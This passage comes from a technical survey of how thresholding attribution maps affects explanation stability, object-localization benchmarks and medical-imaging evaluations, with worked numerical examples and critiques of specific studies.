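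This problem arises whenever K is below 25% and the bar is 0.75. At K = 50%, random maps give each label half of the votes, so the certified share is zero. At K = 30%, the most common label gets 70% of the votes, which is also below the bar. Anani and colleagues used K = 30% to compare all five networks, so the problem does not affect their main ranking of methods. For smaller K, a fairer measure is the number of pixels certified as important divided by the number that the rule selects. With K = 10%, a method that certified 4% of all pixels as important would score 40%.

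### Adding features to an explanation

A different kind of guarantee addresses errors in the labels. If a few regions just below the cut-off should have been labeled important, a user may want to know whether the network's prediction from the selected regions would stay the same after adding them.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, study this question for binary explanations, which mark each feature as selected or not. The network receives only the selected features, with the rest masked. In one example, the patches that LIME selected were enough for a vision transformer to recognize a loggerhead sea turtle, but adding three more patches from the same photograph changed the prediction to "coral reef".

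An explanation is hard stable with radius *r* if adding any set of up to *r* features leaves the prediction unchanged. The stability rate at radius *r* is the fraction of all such sets that leave it unchanged, which Jin and colleagues call soft stability. A rate of 100% is the same as hard stability. Neither property covers removing features, so neither shows what happens if some features were wrongly selected as important.

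Checking hard stability directly takes too many runs. Jin and colleagues divided images into 196 patches and selected the top 25%, leaving 147 that could be added. There are about 530,000 ways to add up to three of them and about 10¹⁵ ways to add ten.

Multiplicative Smoothing, which Xue, Alur and Wong proposed in 2023, avoids this search by changing the classifier. It keeps each feature with probability λ, masks the others, and averages the network's outputs over many random masks. A feature can influence the average only in the fraction λ of cases where it is visible, so adding one feature changes any class probability by at most λ. In the worst case, adding a features lowers the leading class by aλ and raises the runner-up by aλ. The prediction is therefore safe up to

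a = (leading probability − second probability) / (2λ)

The difference between the probabilities can't exceed 1, so the radius can't exceed 1/(2λ). With λ = 0.5, the method can guarantee that the label won't change for at most one added feature, and with λ = 0.25 for at most two. If the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.15 and λ = 0.25, the radius is 1.2, so the guarantee covers one added feature. A smaller λ raises the limit, but at λ = 0.25 the network receives on average only about 12 of the 49 selected patches, and its accuracy falls. As with the pixel certificates, the guarantee applies to the smoothed model, not the original.

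Jin and colleagues' alternative leaves the classifier alone and estimates the stability rate by sampling. To be within ε of the true rate with probability 1 − δ, it needs

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

random additions. With ε and δ both 0.1, this is 150 runs, however many features the image has. If 141 of the 150 additions leave the prediction unchanged, the estimated rate is 94% and the user can be 90% confident that the true rate is at least 84%.

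Jin and colleagues also use sampling to certify what they call hard stability, although its definition allows no exceptions. If all 150 sampled additions leave the prediction unchanged, one can be 90% confident that no more than about 1.5% of possible additions would change it. For additions of up to three patches, that still allows about 8,000 exceptions. When they report that sampling certifies much larger radii than Multiplicative Smoothing, they are therefore comparing a claim about most additions with a proof about all of them. The weaker claim may be enough for a user worried about accidental labelling errors, but someone worried about deliberate manipulation would need the proof. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates are statistical and may be insufficient for some high-stakes uses.

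The radius is also easy to misread, because the sets within it are not spread evenly across sizes. Of the ways to add up to three patches, 98% add exactly three. At a nominal radius of 100, however, most sets contain about 74 patches, half of those available, so the result gives little information about adding 100.

The experiments used 2,000 ImageNet photographs, 10,653 short texts from Twitter, three image classifiers and the language model RoBERTa. For images, explanations from LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than those from Integrated Gradients and another gradient-based method, and all four methods had higher rates than randomly selected patches. For text, the methods performed similarly. LIME can do well on this measure despite its poor consistency between runs, because two runs can select different patches that are each enough to hold the prediction steady.

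Mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, generally raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. Jin and colleagues also prove that smoothing raises a lower bound on the rate by multiplying the bound's distance from 100% by λ. If the bound is 60% for the original classifier, it is 80% at λ = 0.5. A higher lower bound doesn't prove that the rate itself rises, so the experiments matter more. But Jin and colleagues selected the features at random in those experiments, and the gain for real explanations could be different.

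Another gap in the definition is that it compares the prediction after adding features with the prediction from the selected features alone, not with the prediction for the full image. If the network labels almost any heavily masked photograph "spider web", the features selected to explain a photograph of a dog could produce that label and still have a high stability rate. The rate is therefore best used after checking that the selected features reproduce the original prediction.

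## Object-localization benchmarks that vary the threshold

The studies described so far mostly kept the threshold rule fixed and changed the input, the network or the random samples. Researchers in weakly supervised object localization instead take one map per image, try many thresholds, and compare the results with an object that a person has marked.

### From a classifier to a box

In weakly supervised localization, a network learns to classify images from labels such as "duck", without any information about where the duck is. This is attractive because drawing boxes by hand costs far more than naming what a picture contains. The usual way to get a box from the trained classifier has five steps:

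1. Compute the attribution map for the correct class and rescale it so that the highest score is 1.
2. Label every pixel with a score of at least τ important.
3. Group touching important pixels into connected areas and keep the largest.
4. Draw the smallest box that contains this area.
5. Compute the box's IoU with a box that a person drew, and count a hit if it is at least 0.5.

Most methods build on class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM. It applies to networks that end by averaging each feature map Aₖ over the image and adding up the averages with weights wₖ. CAM skips the averaging and applies the same weights to every cell:

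CAM = Σₖ wₖAₖ

The class score is then the average of the map's cells plus any constant term. For such a network, Grad-CAM's weights are the same up to a constant factor, so the two maps differ only because Grad-CAM removes negative values.

### How a small change moves the box

In this invented example, a row of 14 cells crosses a photograph of a dog and a ball. The dog occupies cells 3 to 10, with its head in cells 3 to 5 and its neck in cell 6. The ball occupies cells 12 to 14.

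| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

| Cut-off | Connected areas | Box | IoU with the dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3–14 | 3–14 | 0.67 |
| 0.20 | 3–10 and 12–14 | 3–10 | 1.00 |
| 0.28 | 3–10 | 3–10 | 1.00 |
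| 0.30 | 3–5 and 7–10 | 7–10 | 0.50 |
| 0.42 | 3–5 and 7–8 | 3–5 | 0.38 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.28 to 0.30 removes only the neck cell from the mask, leaving seven of its eight cells. But this splits the dog in two, and the box shrinks to the rear half, which doesn't include the highest-scoring cell. At 0.42 the rear has lost two more cells and the head is the largest area, so the box moves to the head and shares no cells with the previous box. Lowering the cut-off from 0.20 to 0.10 joins the dog to the ball.

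Noise in the scores can have the same effect. If the cut-off is 0.28 and each pass adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the neck's score falls below the cut-off in 31% of passes, and the box then loses half of the dog.

In a real image, two parts of an object can connect along many paths, so one pixel rarely decides the outcome. The parts separate when the cut-off rises above the lowest score on every path between them. A box is therefore stable only if the cut-off is far from the scores at which parts separate and from the scores at the object's edge.

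### Separating the map from the cut-off

Early localization papers chose their cut-offs in different ways. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, found that the original CAM paper used 0.2, a later one used 0.15, and another searched over a range of values. The papers also differed in whether they subtracted the lowest score before dividing by the highest. One method's code included this subtraction even though its paper left it out.

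Subtracting the map's minimum can matter a lot because CAM scores can be negative. If the software rescales a map from [−0.5, 1] to [0, 1], a cut-off of 0.15 corresponds to −0.275 on the original scale. The cut-off then labels pixels with original scores between −0.275 and 0 as important, even though they count against the class.

A fixed cut-off can also make a method look better even when its map contains no new information. Taking the square root of every score in the dog example makes the map flatter without changing the order of the cells. At a cut-off of 0.30, the box then covers cells 3 to 14, and its IoU rises from 0.50 to 0.67. Both maps have an IoU of 1 at their best cut-offs.

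Choe and colleagues argued that real comparisons had this problem. Several methods developed after CAM tried to spread the map over the whole object, for example by hiding parts of the training images, which changed the distribution of scores. One of them, ACoL, tended to produce flatter maps than the others.

They proposed two measures that don't depend on a preset cut-off. For datasets with boxes, BoxAcc(τ) is the share of images that are hits at cut-off τ, and

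MaxBoxAcc = the largest value of BoxAcc(τ) over all τ

The best τ is the same for every image in the dataset, so a method still loses hits if its images need different cut-offs.

For datasets in which people have marked the object's exact pixels, they used pixel average precision (PxAP). At each cut-off, precision is the share of important pixels that belong to the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that are important. As the cut-off falls, recall rises, and

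PxAP = Σ precision(τₗ) × (recall(τₗ) − recall(τₗ₋₁))

The dog map has a PxAP of 1, because every dog cell scores higher than every other cell. PxAP doesn't use connected areas, so the jumps in the box don't affect it. It does pool the pixels of all images at each cut-off. If a second image's map also ranked its pixels perfectly but had background scores of 0.5, the pooled PxAP would be below 1.

### What remained of the reported progress

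Choe and colleagues retested CAM and five later methods with three network architectures on three datasets: ImageNet, photographs of 200 bird species (CUB), and a set of everyday objects with pixel masks (OpenImages). They tried 30 random combinations of settings for each method and chose among them using the same small set of images with human-annotated boxes or masks. The table gives averages over the three architectures.

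| | ImageNet, MaxBoxAcc | Birds, MaxBoxAcc | OpenImages, PxAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
| Best later method on that dataset | 63.8 | 70.8 | 59.5 |
| Blob in the centre of every image | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 |
| Network trained on the human boxes or masks | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 |

CAM's overall average score was 63.8, and the best later method's was 64.0. The 0.2-point gap is too small to count as progress, because individual results ranged from 7.4 points below CAM's to 5.2 points above. Earlier papers had reported much larger gains, with the share of birds both classified and located correctly rising from 49.4% to 62.3%, and the equivalent figure for ImageNet from 43.6% to 48.7%.

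Giving each method its best cut-off explains only part of this. The earlier figures also depended on classification accuracy, and Choe and colleagues list unequal use of human-drawn boxes and different training settings as other causes. Training length and batch size alone could change localization accuracy by about 10 points. Still, in their curves of accuracy against cut-off, the methods reach similar peaks at different cut-offs, which is direct evidence that a fixed cut-off favours some methods over others.

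They later concluded that their procedure was flawed, because they had tested each network at the point in training where it localized best on the images with human boxes, and early in training these peaks were partly noise. They repeated the comparison with fully trained networks and a revised measure, MaxBoxAccV2, which averages the hit rates for required IoUs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and considers boxes around all connected areas instead of only the largest. All five later methods then scored below CAM on average, by 0.3 to 2.0 points.

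The blob is a useful baseline because it is a smooth peak in the middle of the picture, the same for every image and unrelated to any network. It still gets a hit on more than half of the ImageNet photographs, for a MaxBoxAcc of 52.5. CAM scores 11 points higher.

### Why the best cut-off differs

Choe and colleagues found that the best cut-off for drawing a box varied widely between architectures and datasets. Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars (2021), in *MinMaxCAM*, give a reason for the difference between architectures. With VGG16, the map often covered only the most distinctive part of the object, such as a bird's head. With MobileNetV2, a smaller network designed for phones, it often spread onto the background. Background made up more than 10% of the box in about half of the test images with MobileNetV2, compared with about a quarter with VGG16. A map that covers too little of the object benefits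 from a lower cut-off than one that spreads onto the background.

But even the best cut-off can't fix a map whose scores are in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues changed the map itself by adjusting the weights wₖ. They multiplied each training image by its own map and compared the network's internal features for the masked and full images. One penalty kept these features similar, which stops the map from shrinking to a small part of the object. The other kept masked images of the same class similar to each other, which removes backgrounds that vary between images. With VGG16, this raised MaxBoxAcc from 71.1 to 83.9 on the birds and from 61.1 to 64.6 on ImageNet. Each method was scored at its best of 100 cut-offs, so the gain doesn't come from calibration.

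The best cut-off also varies between images from the same source. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Weight Self-Matching Visual Explanation for CNNs on SAR Images*, drew boxes around ships and aircraft in satellite radar images. In their main example, a cut-off of 45% of the highest score worked well. At 30%, the box included too much background, and above 45% it covered only part of the target. When they compared three cut-offs, the best one differed from image to image. They show only a few examples and don't measure accuracy, so the study doesn't establish how common the problem is.

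### Choosing the cut-off without human boxes

MaxBoxAcc uses the human-drawn boxes in the test set to choose the best threshold. People who use weakly supervised localization because they have no boxes can't do this. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* that the measure overstates the accuracy users will get. They also object to using human-drawn boxes to choose between trained models. If such boxes are available, training on them directly works better, as the last row of the earlier table shows.

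They propose generating boxes automatically for a separate set of validation images and using these both to select the model and to set one cut-off. They tried three sources:

- Selective Search merges neighbouring patches of similar appearance into candidate objects and needs no training.
- A region proposal network (RPN) is a network trained on human boxes from other datasets to find objects of any kind.
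- CLIP is a network trained on pairs of images and captions. Murtaza and colleagues gave it the class name, made a map, and applied Otsu's method to get a box.

The first two propose many boxes per image. To pick one, they kept the boxes that contained the peak of a classifier's CAM and chose among them by the classifier's response. The table gives MaxBoxAcc for CAM on the bird images. For each row, they used that row's boxes on the validation images to select the model.

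| Source of validation boxes | Average IoU with human boxes | Cut-off from human boxes in the test set | Cut-off from validation boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 70.4 | 69.2 |
| RPN | 71% | 70.4 | 68.9 |
| CLIP | 69% | 69.8 | 68.0 |
| Selective Search | 40% | 61.2 | 22.8 |

The first row isolates the advantage of choosing the cut-off on the test set, which is 1.2 points. For the five methods that use convolutional networks, it ranged from 0.8 to 3.1 points on the birds and was at most about 0.2 on ImageNet. The advantage is small because the cut-off is a single number fitted to thousands of images, so it can overfit only slightly. Choe and colleagues' measure therefore overstates accuracy, but not by much if the user has some human-drawn boxes for similar images.

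The last row gives a stronger reason for caution. Boxes from Selective Search were good enough to select a model that scored 61.2, but setting the cut-off with the same boxes reduced its score to 22.8. The model and its maps were the same in both cases, so the cut-off alone caused the 38-point drop. A plausible explanation is that random errors in the boxes largely cancel when they all affect one number, but a consistent error does not. If the boxes are usually too small, for example, the cut-off that fits them best will be too high for the real objects.

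Murtaza and colleagues also say that automatic rules such as Otsu's method understate how well a map can localize an object. In the dog example, Otsu's method puts the cut-off between 0.45 and 0.50, because the dog's rear scores closer to the background than to the head. The box then covers only the head and counts as a miss, although another cut-off would have given a perfect box.

Their evidence doesn't show how large this effect is, because in their main comparison they also selected the model by its classification accuracy. Localization tends to peak early in training and then decline while classification is still improving. With the cut-off taken from the test set in both cases, CAM scored 70.4 on the birds when they selected the model with human boxes, but 29.4 when they selected it by classification accuracy. Much of the loss they show for Otsu's method may therefore come from the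 choice of model.

Finally, they recommend reporting the average IoU as well as hits, because the 0.5 requirement is itself a threshold. A box with an IoU of 0.49 counts as a miss and one with 0.51 as a hit. In their ImageNet results, the two measures rank CAM and a method called Hide-and-Seek in opposite orders. CAM had slightly more hits (64.1% against 63.8%) but a lower average IoU (57.9% against 58.5%).

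### Cut-offs that adapt to the image

The automatic boxes still give one cut-off for the whole dataset. Other rules are meant to find a suitable cut-off for each image, using only that image's map or the network.

A percentile rule replaces the map's maximum with a high percentile of its scores, so that one extreme score can't move the cut-off far. In the dog example, if the cut-off were 20% of the maximum, a rise in the top score from 1.0 to 1.5 would raise the cut-off from 0.2 to 0.3 and move the box off the head, even though the head's score went up. Bae, Noh and Kim proposed a percentile rule for localization in 2020. Percentile rules are sensitive to the object's size. If an object fills 5% of the image, the 90th percentile is a background score, and a cut-off set at a fraction of that score may be so low that the mask covers most of the picture.

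Zhai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Background Activation Suppression for Weakly Supervised Object Localization and Semantic Segmentation*, used the network to choose a cut-off for each image. They made masks at a series of cut-offs and computed two penalties for each. The first is the network's class score for the area outside the mask, divided by its score for the whole image. The second increases with the size of the mask. A mask that is too small leaves part of the object outside, which raises the first penalty, and one that is too large has a higher second penalty, so they kept the mask with the smallest total.

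They tested the rule on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with a human label for every pixel, and measured the mean IoU over 21 classes. The rule raised CAM's score from 48.8% with one global cut-off to 49.5%. Four other mapping methods gained between 0.1 and 0.5 points. Their own method gained the least because its accuracy already depended less on the cut-off.

These gains are surprisingly small, given how much the best cut-off varies between images. The rule may often fail to find it, and they don't report the results of using the best cut-off for each image. Changing the map helped far more. Their method reached 57.7% with a global cut-off, 8.9 points above CAM.

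Choosing a cut-off for each image can also make labels less stable, which an average IoU doesn't show. If the total penalty is 0.410 at a cut-off of 0.28 and 0.412 at 0.42, a slight change to the image can make the second penalty the lower one. In the dog example, the box would then shrink from the whole dog to its head.

A third option is to look for a plateau, meaning a range of cut-offs over which the number of connected areas stays constant, so that a small change in the cut-off can't join or split any of them. However, a plateau guarantees neither a correct box nor a stable one. In the dog example, the longest plateau is from 0.50 to 1.00, where the only area is the head or a part of it. The next longest is from 0.29 to 0.50, where there are two areas, and the box jumps from the rear to the head within that range.

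Scattered regions are also a problem in industrial inspection. *Image-Intrinsic Priors for Integrated Circuit Defect Detection and Novel Class Discovery* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an adaptive cut-off to extract the main connected regions from maps of possible chip defects, because existing rules often leave many small false regions. The maps show how badly a network reconstructs each part of an image from the image's normal parts. They are not attribution maps, and a defect is a small anomaly against a regular background, so success on them is weak evidence that the cut-off would work on attribution maps of objects such as dogs or ducks.

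Another approach is to fill the gaps in the map before applying a threshold. Cai and Abhayaratne (2025) point out in *Region-CAM* that LayerCAM, which combines several layers of the network, often gives one object several separate peaks. They average the scores over superpixels, which they find by grouping similar features in the network, so all the pixels in a superpixel get the same score and cross the threshold together. This can bridge a gap like the dog's neck, but any change of label then affects the whole superpixel.

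On the PASCAL VOC training images, this raised the mean IoU from 46.5% for CAM to 60.1%. The two groups' figures for plain CAM on this dataset, 46.5% and 48.8%, differ by 2.3 points, while Zhai and colleagues gained only 0.7 points by adapting the threshold. Details of the set-up can therefore matter more than the choice between a global and an image-specific threshold.

Simple thresholds are still common. Cai and Abhayaratne describe simple threshold comparisons as the way to turn maps into object locations, and Sun and colleagues leave adaptive cut-offs to future work.

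### A good box and a faithful map

A localization benchmark scores a map by how well it covers the object, whatever evidence the network used. Choe and colleagues prove that even a perfect map of the evidence can fail this test. Suppose the probability that an image contains a duck is 0.95 given a patch showing a duck's head, 0.70 given a patch of water, and 0.60 given a patch showing a duck's feet. If the map gives each patch its true probability, any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water, so no threshold can separate the whole duck from its surroundings.

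Zhai and colleagues found this problem with boats, whose maps spread onto the water. When they trained the network with extra images meant to weaken such associations, the IoU for boats rose by 16 points because what the network relied on had changed. For the original network, a map that left out the water might have scored higher in the benchmark while hiding the network's faulty reliance on water.

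The opposite error is also possible. Zhai and colleagues gradually enlarged a mask over the object and found that the classification loss was close to zero when the mask covered only part of it, so the network could classify the image from that part alone. A faithful map might mark little else, and its box would then have a low IoU. Methods that spread the map over the whole object improve the box, but they may mark pixels as important that the network didn't need.

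Benchmark scores also provide little information about whether a label would repeat. If two retrained networks each locate the object in 63.5% of images, they might succeed on exactly the same images, or both succeed on as few as 27% of images and disagree on the other 73%. Finding out would require comparing the two networks' boxes image by image, using a cut-off chosen beforehand.

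## Medical imaging studies of thresholded maps

Doctors who look at a diagnostic network's attribution map usually want to know whether the network used the diseased tissue. Researchers test this by thresholding the map and comparing the regions that remain with areas that clinicians marked on the same image. As in the object benchmarks, a faithful map scores badly if the network relied on something else. Some medical researchers have also trained the same network several times to see whether the important regions are the same each time.

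### Chest X-rays

*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (Sigut, Fumero and colleagues, 2023) summarizes two often-cited studies of chest X-rays. In the first, from around 2020, Arun and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on networks that detect pneumonia or a collapsed lung. They measured repeatability, a form of retraining consistency, by comparing the maps of two InceptionV3 networks trained from different random starting weights. Repeatability varied greatly between methods, but for every method it tended to be higher than the agreement between networks with different architectures.

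In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta and colleagues compared seven saliency methods with a human benchmark. Grad-CAM did better than the other six, but all seven performed significantly worse than the benchmark.

In *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics*, Du, Jena and colleagues (2025) made masks as Saporta and colleagues had, using a threshold to keep the most strongly highlighted parts of each map. They trained small networks on 78,034 images from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, to distinguish between five conditions and healthy lungs. They trained each of three model types five times, changing only the random starting weights, and tested them on 91 images.

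Accuracy varied substantially from run to run, as did the IoU between the masks and the experts' marks. A third measure, which penalises confusion between unrelated conditions more heavily, hardly changed. A hospital that checked only this measure would not notice that the important regions had moved.

If average IoU differs by 0.05 between two runs, the average size of the change per image must be at least 0.05. It could be much larger, because gains on some images cancel losses on others. Accuracy varied too, so some of the variation in IoU may come from changed predictions.

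### Glaucoma and the choice of a high cut-off

Sigut and colleagues studied retraining in more detail with networks that diagnose glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, from photographs of the back of the eye. They trained each of four architectures five times, leaving out a different fifth of the 591 training images each time. They then made maps for 148 test images and labelled a pixel important if its score was at least 75% of the map's maximum.

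To avoid comparing single pixels, they divided each image into seven sectors, six in the optic disc (where the nerve enters the eye) and one for the background. Each sector's score was the share of important pixels that lay in it. The rank correlation between two networks therefore used 7 × 148 = 1,036 scores.

The researchers began with nine attribution methods and dropped two, guided backpropagation and Score-CAM, because their maps changed too little when the networks were trained on data with half the labels altered. Score-CAM is a relative of Grad-CAM that masks the image with each feature map and weights that map by the resulting class score.

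For the remaining seven methods, the median correlation between training runs was generally between 0 and 0.25 for VGG19 and InceptionV3, and higher for ResNet50 and Xception. As a baseline, Sigut and colleagues compared trained networks with networks that had random weights, and found correlations of up to about 0.25 in absolute value. The medians for VGG19 and InceptionV3 were therefore mostly within the range of this baseline.

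This is a poor result given how similar the training runs were. Any two runs shared three-quarters of their training images, and all runs of an architecture started from the same ImageNet weights, except in the new final layers.

The threshold may be part of the reason. If the scores of a 224 × 224 gradient map follow an exponential distribution, only about ten pixels reach 75% of the maximum. If the largest score were 20% higher, only about two pixels would reach the threshold. All seven sector scores would then depend on a handful of pixels. Sigut and colleagues chose 75% by trial, because using only the maximum or averaging the scores in each sector gave noisy results. A lower threshold would include more pixels and might give steadier sector scores.

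They also caution that low agreement does not necessarily mean the attribution method is flawed, because equally accurate networks can rely on different parts of the image.

The maps didn't match medical practice well either. Early glaucoma mostly thins the rim of the optic disc in its upper and lower sectors on the temple side. But the sectors that most often had the highest score were the background, the nasal sector (nearest the nose) and the temporal sector (nearest the temple), with average probabilities from 14.6% to 28.2%, compared with 14.3% if all seven sectors were equally likely to come first. The score doesn't correct for a sector's size, so scattered pixels would favour large sectors. These figures are therefore weak evidence that the networks relied on those three areas, but they show that the maps seldom single out the places a doctor would check first.

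Agreement between architectures was lower still, with average correlations of around 0.125. Chmiel, Kwiecień and Motyka (2023), in *Saliency Map and Deep Learning in Binary Classification of Brain Tumours*, got much higher numbers with a different measure. They applied Otsu's method to CAM and Grad-CAM maps of brain images and found average IoUs between architectures of 0.45 to 0.85. These numbers are hard to interpret without the sizes of the masks, because two unrelated masks that each cover half of the image have an IoU of about a third. Chmiel and colleagues chose Otsu's method over a fixed cut-off, which they expected to fail because some networks produce stronger activations than others and some tumours are easier to see.

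### Testing several cut-offs

Costa da Silva's *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (2026) tested whether the choice of cut-off changes which attribution method looks best. The networks classified small patches of microscope images by whether they contained breast cancer that had spread to a lymph node. Pathologists had marked the cancer in 2,847 of the patches. The table gives the average IoU between the thresholded maps and the pathologists' marks for one network, EfficientNetB3.

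| Method | Cut-off 0.3 | Otsu's method | Cut-off 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| LIME, average of three ways to form superpixels | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| SHAP | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| LIME, square grids | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

The methods rank in the same order in every column. Costa da Silva concludes that the differences between methods reflect the quality of the maps rather than the threshold. That conclusion is reasonable for this network and these three rules.

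The cut-off matters almost as much as the method. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers Grad-CAM++'s score by 0.12, while the gap between the best and worst methods is 0.13 or 0.14. Grad-CAM++ scores higher than SHAP at every cut-off, but its score at 0.7 is lower than SHAP's at 0.3. Comparing scores from two papers that used different cut-offs could therefore rank the methods wrongly. Scores were highest at the lowest cut-off tested, so a lower one might give higher scores.

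Muhammad and Bendechache (2025), in *More than just a heatmap*, report a similar result for brain MRI scans. They compared Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP with the built-in maps of their own network, SpikeNet. Their default cut-off was 0.5, and they state that the ranking stayed the same with percentile cut-offs and Otsu's method. But they list results only for cut-offs from 0.4 to 0.6, and they changed another setting at the same time. The scores at the default setting match those they give for a single MRI slice, so the check may have used only one image.

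Their measure, XAlign, is also insensitive to the cut-off by design. Let w be the share of the map's total score that lies inside the tumour, and let b be 1 minus the largest gap between the outlines of the map and the tumour, divided by the image's longest side. Then

XAlign = 0.5w + 0.4b − 0.1(1 − w)

Since w uses the continuous scores, the cut-off mainly affects b. On a 224 × 224 image, a 10-pixel increase in outline error lowers XAlign by only 0.4 × 10/224 ≈ 0.018. The scores of the four methods varied by 0.014 to 0.027 across the settings, so the outlines could have moved by about 10 pixels.

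By its formula, XAlign can't exceed 0.90, but Muhammad and Bendechache report an average of 0.929 for SpikeNet on breast ultrasound images. Some of the published scores must have come from a different calculation, so the study adds little to the evidence that rankings hold when the threshold changes.

### A ranking that changed

In another study, which compared networks rather than attribution methods, the threshold did change the ranking. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistency between Human Observation and Deep Learning Models*, trained three networks to recognize drowning in CT scans of dead bodies. Four radiological technologists marked signs of drowning, such as fluid in the airways, on 150 images. The study compared these marks with the full area of Score-CAM maps and with the smaller area left after thresholding by Otsu's method. The table gives median IoUs. The last two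 columns give estimates of the mask's size relative to the marked area, calculated from the reported medians for how much of each the other covered.

| Network | IoU, full map | IoU after Otsu | Relative size, full map | Relative size after Otsu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.48 | 0.19 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| VGG16 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 7 | 3 |

AlexNet ranked first on the full maps and second after thresholding. Its full map was about the right size, so removing three-quarters of it made it much worse. The map from Inception-ResNet-V2 was about seven times too large, so shrinking it helped slightly. A ranking is likely to stay the same when the cut-off changes only if the maps have similar distributions of scores, as they may have had in the lymph-node study.

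The result also depended on who drew the marks. Zeng and colleagues counted an IoU of at least 0.5 as consistent. AlexNet's full maps met this criterion for two technologists (0.50 and 0.52) but not for the other two (0.42 and 0.49).

The two studies also differ on whether more accurate networks have better maps. Costa da Silva reports a rank correlation of 0.81 between classification performance and IoU over 15 combinations of method and network. Recalculating it from the 15 published averages, which cover only three networks, gives about 0.50. In the drowning study, the network with the lowest classification performance had the full maps that best matched the human marks, so maps need checking even when a network is accurate.

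### Why stable rankings can hide unstable labels

Methods are ranked by their average scores over many images, but a doctor sees the map for one patient. Suppose a tumour covers 100 pixels. At a low cut-off, a method marks 120 pixels as important, 79 of them in the tumour, for an IoU of 79/141 = 0.56. At a high cut-off, it marks only 50 of those 120 pixels, 46 of them in the tumour, for an IoU of 46/104 = 0.44. These IoUs match the scores of Grad-CAM++ at cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7. The method could keep its first place at both cut-offs even though 70 of the 120 pixels, or 58%, are no longer marked at the higher one.

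As with the object benchmarks, even an unchanged score doesn't show that the labels stayed the same. If one trained network marks the left half of a tumour and another marks the right half, each marked region has an IoU of 0.5 with the doctor's outline, but the two regions have an IoU of 0 with each other.

For Grad-CAM++ with Otsu's method, Costa da Silva gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.515 to 0.525 for the average IoU. The interval is narrow because there are thousands of patches, but the standard deviation across patches is 0.14, so the score for any one patch is much less certain. The interval also treats the trained network as fixed, so it doesn't include the variation that Du and colleagues found between training runs.

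### Leaving out maps with small masks

To exclude uninformative maps, Costa da Silva counted a patch only if at least 5% of its pixels (461 in a 96 × 96 patch) were above Otsu's cut-off. This rule can raise the average IoU, because a small mask can't have a high IoU with a large tumour. If the mask covers 4% of the patch and the tumour covers 40%, the IoU is at most 0.10.

For example, suppose a method has an average IoU of 0.52 on the patches the rule keeps and 0.05 on the 10% of patches it excludes. Its average over all patches would be 0.47. That difference is larger than the gap between first and second place in the table, so the exclusions could change the ranking if the rule removes more maps for some methods than for others.

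The rule can also remove correct maps. A patch in this dataset counts as cancerous if at least one pixel in its central area contains cancer, so an accurate map may mark less than 5% of the patch.

Costa da Silva doesn't state how many maps the rule removed, and gives the number of patches as 2,847 throughout. The analysis was also supposed to exclude patches that the network misclassified. Based on the networks' sensitivities, this alone should remove about 140 patches for EfficientNetB3 and 250 for VGG19. A fairer report would give the number of exclusions for each method and the average IoU with and without the excluded maps.

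A nearly flat map can also pass the 5% rule without containing useful information. When cancer fills the whole patch, covering any one part hardly changes the output, so LIME gives every part a low weight. Rescaling the map from 0 to 1 magnifies the tiny differences between these weights, and the cut-off then divides the patch largely according to noise. Checking the range of the scores before rescaling would catch these maps more reliably than counting the pixels above the cut-off.

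### Fading regions instead of hiding them

Researchers who study brain activity have a similar problem with thresholds. Their maps show a statistic for each point in the brain, such as how strongly activity rises during a task relative to the uncertainty in the measurement, and figures usually hide every point below a cut-off. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, recommend "transparent thresholding", which Allen and colleagues proposed in 2012. Points above the cut-off appear in full colour with an outline, and points below it fade gradually. In their first example the fading is quadratic, which corresponds to

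opacity = (value / cut-off)²

A point at 90% of the cut-off is then 81% opaque, and a point at half of the cut-off is 25% opaque.

In that example, the usual figure shows a single active cluster on the right side of the brain, which suggests that only that side is involved in the task. The faded version also shows a weaker response in the matching area on the left, so the activity is much more symmetrical than it appears in the usual figure.

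Taylor and colleagues also argue that hiding results makes figures too sensitive to arbitrary features of a study, such as the number of subjects. For example, if the average response in a region is half the standard deviation between subjects, the expected statistic is 0.5 × √n for n subjects. With a cut-off of 3.3, the region is typically hidden with 40 subjects (3.2) and visible with 50 (3.5). Chance differences between the added subjects can also push the statistic back below the cut-off, so a cluster can vanish and return as the study grows. With fading, the region would be about 92% opaque at 40 subjects, so a reader would see that little had changed by 50.

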